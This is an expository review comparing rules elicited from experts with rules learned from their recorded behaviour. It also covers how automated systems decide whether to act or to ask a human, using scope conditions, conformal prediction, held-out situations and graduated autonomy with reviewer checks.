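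How the expert system compared with the programs depended on how the researchers counted mistakes. The expert system got 43.3 per cent right and the best program 48.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On a measure that corrects for lucky guesses, the expert system came third out of 37. When the researchers treated the classes as numbers, so that a near miss counted as a small error, seven programs did significantly better than the expert system.

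The comparison put the expert system at a disadvantage because the programs learned from the correct class of each loan, not from the loan officers' decisions. A program trained only on those decisions would have copied the officers' mistakes. But Ben-David and Frank left the programs on their default settings, and a specialist might have improved their results.

Ben-David and Frank also list earlier comparisons. Creecy and others found in 1992 that a program that looked up similar past cases clearly beat an expert system at the US Census Bureau. Musen reported in 1989 that an expert system for medical diagnosis had an advantage over traditional statistical methods.

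### A rule that the examples don't contain

Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* illustrates when a stated rule should do better than one learned from examples. He imagined giving a commercial decision-tree program ten pairs of numbers, such as (3, 3) and (6, 7), labelled "yes" if the two numbers were equal and "no" if they weren't. Anyone who knew the rule could state it in one sentence. The program could only compare each number with a threshold, so it divided the possible pairs into rectangular areas of "yes" and "no".

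No number in the examples was higher than 10, so all the thresholds lie below 10. The pair (20, 30) gets the same result as (10, 10) on every test, so the program labels it "yes". The tree labels all ten examples correctly, but it cannot represent the rule outside them.

Giving the program the difference between the numbers as an attribute would solve this, but somebody has to think of it. Bloomfield argues that the choice of attributes may be the most important input to rule induction, and that it comes from the expert. He also doubts that experts who can't explain what they know will be any better at choosing a set of examples that covers it. Recording operators at work removes the need to ask them for examples, but someone still has to find out what to record.

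### Advice for maths tutors

The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues repeats the comparison with language models. Its interview rules come from Wang and others, who carried out a cognitive task analysis with four expert maths tutors and drew up three steps for responding to a child's mistake:

1. Infer the type of mistake, such as a guess or a careless slip.
2. Choose a strategy from a list of ten, which includes giving a hint, simplifying the question and encouraging the student.
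3. Identify the intention behind the strategy from another list of ten, which includes motivating the student and diagnosing the mistake.

To learn rules from observation, Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the tutoring conversations, with both the novices' and the experts' replies, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o and asked it to work out the decisions that experts make before replying. One version of the result had eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the student's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give a corrective example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with positive reinforcement.

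They also had GPT-4o write one version of the guidance without seeing any conversations, and another from the conversations in exactly three steps, like the interview framework. They call the second version "LLM+Both", which is easy to misread because it combines the conversations with the three-step format and contains nothing from the interviews.

Cho and colleagues tested the guidance in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o used each version to reply to 122 mistakes from conversations it had not learned from. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

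In the second experiment, people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes after reading one version of the guidance or none. The analysis covered 456 participants. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score for an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
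|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.843 |
| Interview framework | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| From conversations, in three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| From conversations, in any format | 0.716 | −0.088 |

Guidance from the conversations, in any format, therefore beat the interview framework by 0.246 points when GPT-4o used it and by 0.517 points when novices did. Novices using the guidance from the conversations scored slightly above the experts, but the difference could be due to chance. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did about as well as the interview framework.

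### Kindness counted for more than usefulness

Most of the advantage of guidance from conversations came from the scores for caring. In the first experiment, it raised the caring score by 0.448 points more than the interview framework did. The difference in usefulness was 0.170 points and could be due to chance. Among the novices, the difference in caring was 0.818 points, and there was again no clear difference in usefulness.

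The guidance derived from conversations told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort. About 60 per cent of replies from novices who had read it began with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent from novices who had read the guidance GPT-4o wrote without conversations. The derived guidance did change behaviour, but praise may not be what distinguishes expert tutors from novices. In one of the original conversations, a child says that Mike has 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The novice tutor praises the attempt and awards a point. The expert also praises it, then suggests drawing four cookies and erasing three.

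Cho and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to put their knowledge into words, as Polanyi argued. The interview framework points to a simpler explanation. The tutors had been able to state "Encourage the student", which is one of the framework's ten strategies, but a novice using the framework could pick a different strategy and leave the encouragement out. The framework also lists mistakes and strategies without linking them through rules such as "after a careless slip, give a hint". An interviewer who had gone back to the four tutors to ask when they use each strategy, and how they begin a reply, might have produced much stronger guidance.

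The guidance from conversations also has few conditions. It recommends much the same sequence after every mistake, whether the child guessed or misread the question. Comparing these two texts therefore can't show which source is better for finding where a rule stops applying.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a page of tips for tutors of any subject, published by Georgia Highlands College, and its replies scored about as well overall as those based on guidance derived from the conversations. The tips produced more caring replies, while the replies based on the derived guidance scored 0.404 points higher for usefulness. GPT-4o therefore seems to have learned something about teaching maths from the conversations, although the overall score doesn't show it. When the researchers made 420 conversations available instead of 320, the replies based on the derived guidance also scored higher overall.

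### A language model as judge

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, wrote the replies in the first experiment and scored them, so it could have favoured its own style. Cho and colleagues compared its scores with those of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies without knowing how each was produced. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, GPT-4o and the tutors agreed at 0.79 on how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 on how useful it would be in helping a child to learn. Rescoring with xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave similar results, which makes a bias specific to GPT-4o less likely, though both models could still have scored the same kind of reply too highly.

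GPT-4o's replies based on the conversations scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies. Subtracting this from the 0.716 points in the table puts GPT-4o without guidance within about 0.04 points of the experts. Either it could tutor as well as the experts before learning from them, or the scores don't measure part of what experts do well. It is unclear which is true because no child answered any of these replies.

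A score above the experts' also isn't evidence that the guidance captures what experts know. The guidance may combine the best habits of many teachers, much as pruning removed the pilots' slips from the flight clones, or it may add things the judge likes that the experts never did. The difference should matter to an engineer who wants to know how these teachers would handle an unfamiliar situation, though a school that wants good replies may not care.

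The choice of model changed the result too. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model from March 2024, the interview framework beat all the guidance the model derived itself. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025, Cho and colleagues found that guidance from conversations again beat the interview framework but did not differ significantly from guidance written without conversations.

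This last finding weakens the case for observation in this task. If a capable model writes equally good advice without seeing the experts' replies, its advantage over the interviews comes from its general training. Models can draw on a lot of writing about teaching arithmetic. Recordings might matter more for a particular yard, because far less has been published about it.

### Interviews that predict other answers

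Interviews can contain enough information to predict a person's answers to questions the interviewer didn't ask. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer questioned more than 1,000 people in the United States. A language model then used each person's transcript to answer surveys as that person would. The participants took the same surveys themselves, and again two weeks later.

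*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) summarises the original result, in which simulations of 1,052 people reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they took the survey again. If someone gave the same answer both times to 80 per cent of the questions, her simulation would therefore match 68 per cent of her answers. Dividing by the person's own consistency is sensible because no model can predict an answer that she changes at random.

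Park and colleagues screened the survey questions for overlap with the interview, and a later revision of the paper covers both GPT-4o and the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. Their work supports the idea that a long interview reveals more than the answers literally state. But the 85 per cent figure is for survey answers, so both the interview and the test rely on what people say about themselves. An operator's account of her attitude to risk might be better at predicting her questionnaire answers than how hard she brakes.

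### Using both sources together

None of these experiments compared a system given an operator's traces with one given her interview and one given both. The closest work is on The Knowledge Factory, which Webb describes in *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts*. It lets an expert work directly with a learning program, without an engineer in between. *An Experimental Evaluation of Integrating Machine Learning with Knowledge Acquisition* reports that combining the two can produce more accurate rules in less time. Users also found it less difficult than building a system without machine learning. This suggests that a learning program would help firms whose experts already write rules by hand, but it is weaker evidence of how much an interview would add for a firm that already has good recordings.

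Most of these studies withheld a random selection of cases for testing, which leaves similar cases in the training data. To test rules on new situations, researchers would have to withhold every case of a given kind. In the yard, they could remove every record in which it was windy and nobody was near. They would then build one set of rules from the remaining records, another from an interview, and a third from both, and compare all three with what the operator does on a windy day when nobody is near.

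| Task | Sources | Result | Were the test situations novel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing soybean diseases | Pathologists' stated rules; rules induced from diagnosed cases | Induced rules better: first suggestion correct in 97.6% of cases, against 71.8% | No, the same diseases and attributes |
| Grading lecturers | Students' stated rules; models learned from their grades | Learned models better: squared error of 0.319 for the best, against 1.269 | Mostly new combinations of familiar marks |
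| Scoring loans | Hand-built expert system; 36 programs that learned from correct classes | No clear winner by class; seven programs better when classes counted as numbers | No, a random selection of similar loans |
| Replying to maths mistakes, GPT-4o | Framework from interviews; guidance from experts' replies | Guidance from replies better by 0.246 points out of 10 | No, new conversations of the same kind |
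| Replying to maths mistakes, human novices | The same | Guidance from replies better by 0.517 points | No, new conversations of the same kind |
| Replying to maths mistakes, Claude 3 Haiku | Framework from interviews; guidance this model derived | Interview framework better | No, new conversations of the same kind |
| Predicting survey answers | Interviews only | 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers | New questions, but no new situations to act in |

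## How a system decides whether a rule applies to a new situation

In each situation, a system has to decide whether to apply one of its rules, ask the operator or stop. Applying a rule in the wrong place can do damage, but a system that asks about everything saves the operator no work. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a vehicle that stops on a level crossing can be hit by a train. Engineers therefore have to find out from the operator where the vehicle may stop.

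If the operator's answers are reliable, whether the system should act or ask depends on how long a question takes and how much harm a wrong action could do. When a question takes 2 minutes and a wrong action wastes 10 minutes, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong action is above 20 per cent. If a wrong action could injure someone, the system should ask even when that chance is far lower. The chance is hard to estimate in a situation nobody has recorded.

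### Asking where a rule would mislead

A rule's scope condition defines where the rule applies. Operators often leave it out because they would never apply the rule in the wrong place themselves. Two questions can bring it out: "Where would this rule mislead a new colleague?" and "What would make you abandon it?"

The interview in the yard left a gap of this kind. One rule slows the vehicle when people are near, another keeps it at normal speed until it has cleared the crossing, and nobody asked which takes priority. Suppose the interviewer asks the operator what would make her abandon the crossing rule. "If somebody was in front of me I'd stop, crossing or not," she says. She would sound the horn and keep going if somebody were standing beside the track. The crossing rule now has a scope condition, which is that nobody is in the vehicle's path. Checking this condition requires a new attribute,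 because the log records only whether people are near.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) proposes a written form for such conditions, called O-I-B-A-R after its five fields: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Li and Zhao argue that organisations usually give an AI system the normal procedure but leave out the cases in which experienced staff depart from it.

In the customer-service example, OPEN holds the rule: when a customer disputes a price at renewal, acknowledge their feelings before discussing a solution. IS records that this works when the customer is upset and hasn't yet said what they want. BUT records a case where it failed because the customer kept asking how much the refund would be, and more sympathy only increased their frustration. Comparing the two cases shows that the attribute that matters is whether the customer needs to be heard or needs a figure.

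The system may not know a fact about the current customer that it needs to decide whether a rule applies. O-I-B-A-R marks the gap as an open question, which Li and Zhao call a suspension. The system can look up the missing fact, ask for it or hand the case to a person. "Hand over complex cases" then becomes "hand over if you can't tell what the customer needs", which is much easier to follow. The RESULT of the ACTION then confirms the rule, moves a threshold or shows that an attribute is missing.

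The BUT field has to contain a concrete failure. An entry like "It fails when the customer isn't upset" only reverses the IS field and adds no attribute. If an operator states a rule fluently but can't recall it ever failing, Li and Zhao suspect that the rule is too general, and they advise narrowing the situation until she remembers a failure. Operators can remember only dangers that have already caused trouble, so an interviewer should also ask about imagined ones.

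Li and Zhao also give a formula for judging whether more exceptions are likely. If *T* cases in a row have revealed no new attribute, one can be 95 per cent confident that the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*T*). After 100 such cases, this is about 3 per cent. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that conditions stay the same and that operators report their failures. If operators stop reporting because the record could harm them, the rules will look complete before they are.

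Li and Zhao report no trial of O-I-B-A-R, so the idea that rules in this form lead to fewer mistakes is still a hypothesis. Their software only confirms that the notation keeps a known exception separate from a missing fact. This distinction is useful because the system should take a different action when it meets a known exception, but ask a question when a fact is missing.

### Asking often enough to meet a target

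Scope conditions cover only the exceptions that somebody has thought of. A system can also ask whenever it is uncertain, but a language model can be confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past performance to decide how much confidence is enough. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might see a plastic bowl and a metal one. The method works as follows:

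1. Collect calibration cases, which are situations for which a person has marked the right action.
2. For each case, subtract the model's confidence in the right action from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With *N* cases and an acceptable error rate *ε*, the threshold is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, shortlist every action in which the model's confidence is at least 1 minus the threshold.
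5. If the shortlist contains exactly one action, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If this score is 0.8, the shortlist contains every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives 0.75 to slowing, 0.15 to running normally and 0.10 to stopping, the vehicle slows without asking. If it instead gives them 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the system asks whether to slow or run normally.

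If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score. When it is, the shortlist includes the right action, and the person only has to pick it.

This argument holds even if the model is poor, because a worse model only leads to more questions. In a kitchen task, the method met its target of 85 per cent with both models tested, but it asked for help in 67 per cent of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86 per cent with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters.

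However, the target applies only to choosing the plan. The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. The target is also an average over all situations. If one trip in twenty is windy with nobody near, the system could get all of those trips wrong and still be right on 90 per cent of all trips. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for decisions where some failures are more serious than others, so the level crossing should have its own threshold.

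Low error rates require many calibration cases. With 99 cases and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the formula uses the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist, so the system would have to ask every time. It would need at least 999 cases before it could act alone.

### Why the guarantee lapses in a new situation

The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases, and a new kind of situation does not come from that source. Suppose people were nearby in every windy calibration case. A model that had learned to slow down only for people would have done well on all of them. On a windy day with nobody nearby, it might assign a confidence of 0.95 to running normally. The shortlist would then contain only that action, and the vehicle would drive on without asking a question. If that is wrong, the system will repeat the mistake every time this situation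 comes up, whatever target the system has.

Familiar work can also change over time so that it no longer matches the calibration cases. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses conformal prediction to detect failures of a two-armed robot. It lists changes in the surroundings and in operators' behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use.

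The system gets some protection by asking the operator whenever the rival rules disagree, even if the model is confident. It could also ask about every combination of attributes missing from the log, but with 20 attributes, nearly every combination would be missing. Neither check would detect something the log has no column for, such as a loose dog.

### Improvements since 2023

Some later methods adjust the calibration to the new situation. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. When the domain changed on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, its shortlists contained the right answer more often than the standard method's did. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) deals with changes in the mix of cases, such as a yard having more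 night trips than it did during calibration. Both methods need some relevant calibration cases, and there are none for an entirely new kind of situation.

A system can also adjust its threshold as it works. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), the robot predicts a range for the expert's next action and asks for help when the range gets too wide. If the target is for 90 per cent of the expert's actions to fall inside the range, and the step size is 0.1, each action outside widens the range by 0.09 and each action inside narrows it by 0.01. These changes balance when nine in ten actions fall inside, even if the cases don't all come from the same source.

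In one simulation, the expert began putting a cup in a different place. With the new method, the expert intervened about 20 per cent of the time before the goal changed and about 60 per cent in the session when it changed. With an older method, which asks for help when several models disagree, the rate in that session was only about 30 per cent. The extra answers helped the robot learn the new goal sooner. When the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead, the new method did about as well as the older ones. Its guarantee holds only in the long run, so it offers little protection on the first trip in a new situation.

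*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on the success of whole tasks instead of single decisions. The method tries each threshold on a set of calibration tasks and keeps those with so few failures that luck is an unlikely explanation. For example, if the failure limit is 10 per cent and the engineers accept a 5 per cent risk of being misled, 29 runs without a failure would be enough to accept one threshold. If they compare ten thresholds, each needs 51 such runs, because at least one of ten is more likely to do well by luck than a single threshold is.

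In simulation, this method met its target in 11 of 12 settings and asked for help at 14 to 66 per cent of the steps. With one of the three robot models, it averaged 72.0 per cent success, compared with 65.5 per cent when the robot asked equally often but at random moments. However, the targets were modest, at 35 or 40 per cent for the longest tasks, and the expert was another trained program rather than a person. Storing the expert's corrections made the robot more successful and reduced its questions, but it also changed the robot's behaviour, so each update required new calibration cases.

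The 2023 method assumed that the robot could carry out any plan it chose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and uses a model to compare the outcomes with the instruction. The model can also answer "none of the above". If several answers remain on the shortlist, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and learns from the demonstration. People therefore give demonstrations, which take longer than answering questions, only for tasks the robot can't do.

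Asking too often is still a problem. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) notes that even a trigger based on the best available sign of failure interrupts some runs that succeed. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, reduced the number of questions by training a small language model to produce shorter shortlists. At a 95 per cent target, it asked at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary training. On 80 tasks with new objects and a new layout, it produced correct plans for 98.1 per cent while asking at 6 per cent of steps, although the theory didn't guarantee this. But these tasks were of the same four kinds as before, such as picking up one object and putting it next to another.

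### Holding out whole kinds of situation

A random test set can hide a system's failure in a whole kind of situation. Suppose a log contains 1,000 trips, 30 of them in wind with nobody nearby. A random test set of 200 trips will contain about six of these, leaving about 24 in the training data. A system that gets all six wrong can still score 97 per cent.

Engineers should instead remove all 30 trips from both the training and the calibration data, then test the system on them. They can repeat this with other kinds of situation, such as the night shift or the highest wind speeds. For each kind, they should count right actions, wrong actions and questions. Asking is a good result in a situation the system has never seen. But engineers also need to count questions in familiar situations, because otherwise a system that always asks would look perfect. Li and Zhao also suggest withholding a fact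 that the decision depends on and measuring how often the system fails to ask for it.

Engineers can't learn much about rare errors from thirty trips. Even if the system makes no mistakes on them, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, according to the formula for new exceptions. Engineers also can't hold out kinds of situation they haven't thought of. They can get some idea of the harm from an unrecorded attribute by deleting a column from the log, rebuilding the rules and checking the cases where that column made a difference.

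### When an operator's words and actions conflict

Held-out trips show what the operator did, which may differ from what she said she would do. Suppose she says she slows down when gusts exceed 35 km/h and the vehicle is loaded. The log contains 40 trips that meet both conditions, and she slowed on 31 of them. The other nine need an explanation before the system can use the rule.

On three of the nine trips, the load consisted of steel plates lying flat. Flat plates don't swing, so she may have an exception for them that she never mentioned. To check, the interviewer can show her one of these trips next to a similar trip on which she slowed, and ask what was different. If she mentions the plates, the exception still needs to be tested against what she does on later trips, because three trips often have something in common by chance. With 20 irrelevant yes/no attributes, each as often "yes"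 as "no", about five will have the same value on all three trips.

Another three trips were in the last half hour of a shift. She may have given the official answer about these, while in practice people drive faster when they want to go home. Li and Zhao cite research showing that actual work can differ fundamentally from what manuals describe. The interviewer can compare her wording with the site's written procedure, then ask about one particular evening. She may have reasons to withhold the truth, so the question should come from someone who can't discipline her. If the practice differs from the rule, the system shouldn't copy it automatically, because wanting to go home doesn't justify driving faster.

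On two trips, the vehicle was sheltered behind a warehouse while the gauge on the roof measured 45 km/h. The operator followed her own rule, but the logged wind speed was measured in the wrong place. A second gauge on the vehicle would confirm this. If the readings are correct, the program may have inferred the wrong attribute, which could be checked by watching her on a windy day without the extra staff.

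The last trip has nothing obvious in common with the others. When she sees the recording, she says she should have slowed and must have been distracted. A slip should be rare and shouldn't recur under the same conditions, so engineers can leave the rule as it is, just as pruning removes slips from a clone. If she does the same thing again under those conditions, they should look for another explanation, whatever she says.

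### When operators disagree

Two operators may act differently and both be right. One driver may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and a system that averages their steering will hit it. Engineers can avoid this by using one driver's method throughout. Ren and colleagues extended their calibration method to situations with several acceptable actions, where the shortlist only has to contain one of them.

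Operators may also disagree because their situations differ in a way that the log doesn't show. For example, a driver with worn brakes will slow down earlier than one with good brakes. An interviewer can give both drivers the same case and ask each what would make them act as the other does. Their answers may reveal the missing attribute.

Some disagreements between operators are about how much risk is acceptable, such as how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a near miss. More recordings won't settle these disagreements, and neither will a conformal guarantee, which only covers agreement with whoever marked the calibration cases. A majority vote is also a poor solution, especially if several of the operators learned from the same instructor. The person accountable for the yard should decide, and until then the system should ask whenever such a case comes up.

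Even when operators agree, the system could copy either what they usually do or what they do at their best. The results of usual practice are at least known. Improving on it requires a measure of success, such as the yield that guided the rules for the nuclear fuel plant, so that engineers can try a different rule and see whether the results get better. Without such a measure, copying usual practice is generally safer, except where the operators themselves call it a bad habit.

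Good practice may also change over time. Weber and Taneja distinguish three reasons an agent's scores might fall. If the professional has changed her method, the agent needs to observe more. If the agent has got worse, it should go back to an earlier version and a person should review it more often. If the standard has changed, engineers should rescore earlier work by the new standard.

### Giving a system more freedom as corrections fall

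Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice sets how much an agent may do alone separately for each skill. The agent first watches, then drafts work for full review, then prepares work that takes effect only once a person approves it, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

The agent needs only a person's permission to start drafting. To move up after that, it must meet several conditions:

- The share of its outputs that people correct must be lower than it was three review periods earlier.
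- That share must also be below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a reliable automatic quality score, enough outputs must pass it.
- A person must authorise the promotion.

The agent loses a level automatically if corrections become too frequent or if its work becomes too different from what it has seen before. This asymmetry is sensible because wrongly withdrawing freedom usually does less harm than wrongly granting it. However, the published formula requires an agent to reduce its correction rate before it is promoted, so an agent that has never needed a correction could never be promoted.

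Weber and Taneja's pilot didn't test these promotions, so it doesn't show that falling corrections are a safe basis for autonomy. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 before any person had checked them. Giving the agent material that described the professional's method raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and combining several candidate answers brought it back to 0.957. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and they present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism.

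Corrections can also fall because the reviewer has stopped paying attention. If the share of drafts corrected drops from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the agent may have improved, or it may still be making mistakes in 10 per cent of its drafts while the reviewer catches only one in five.

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which somebody occasionally slips the reviewer a draft with a known mistake. If she catches 4 of 20 such drafts, she is probably missing about four in five real mistakes. Dividing the correction rate of 2 per cent by 0.2, the share she catches, gives an estimated error rate of 10 per cent, so the agent shouldn't be promoted. The planted mistakes should be as hard to spot as real ones, and the organisation has to remove them before the drafts take effect.

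### Consent to being recorded

Recording an operator often means recording other people too, such as a nurse's patients or a tutor's pupils. Weber and Taneja say that an organisation must establish a lawful basis for observation, and the rights of the people it observes, before the agent starts watching. They mention that the EU's AI Act may also apply to such recordings in some jurisdictions.

An operator may find it hard to refuse when her employer asks her to take part. She should at least know what the system records, who can see it and whether it could affect her appraisal. Li and Zhao raise the option of keeping accounts of failures separate from the rules drawn from them, and learning records separate from disciplinary ones. Removing names may not be enough, because in a yard with three drivers everyone will know who was on the crossing that day.

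An operator may withdraw her consent to being recorded. Deleting her recordings is simple, but rules based on them may remain in use. If engineers store the supporting cases with each rule, as in ripple-down rules, they can see which rules need new evidence. Refusals also limit what the system can do alone. If nobody on the night shift agrees to be recorded, every night trip is a new situation, and the system should ask an operator before relying on rules it learned during the day.
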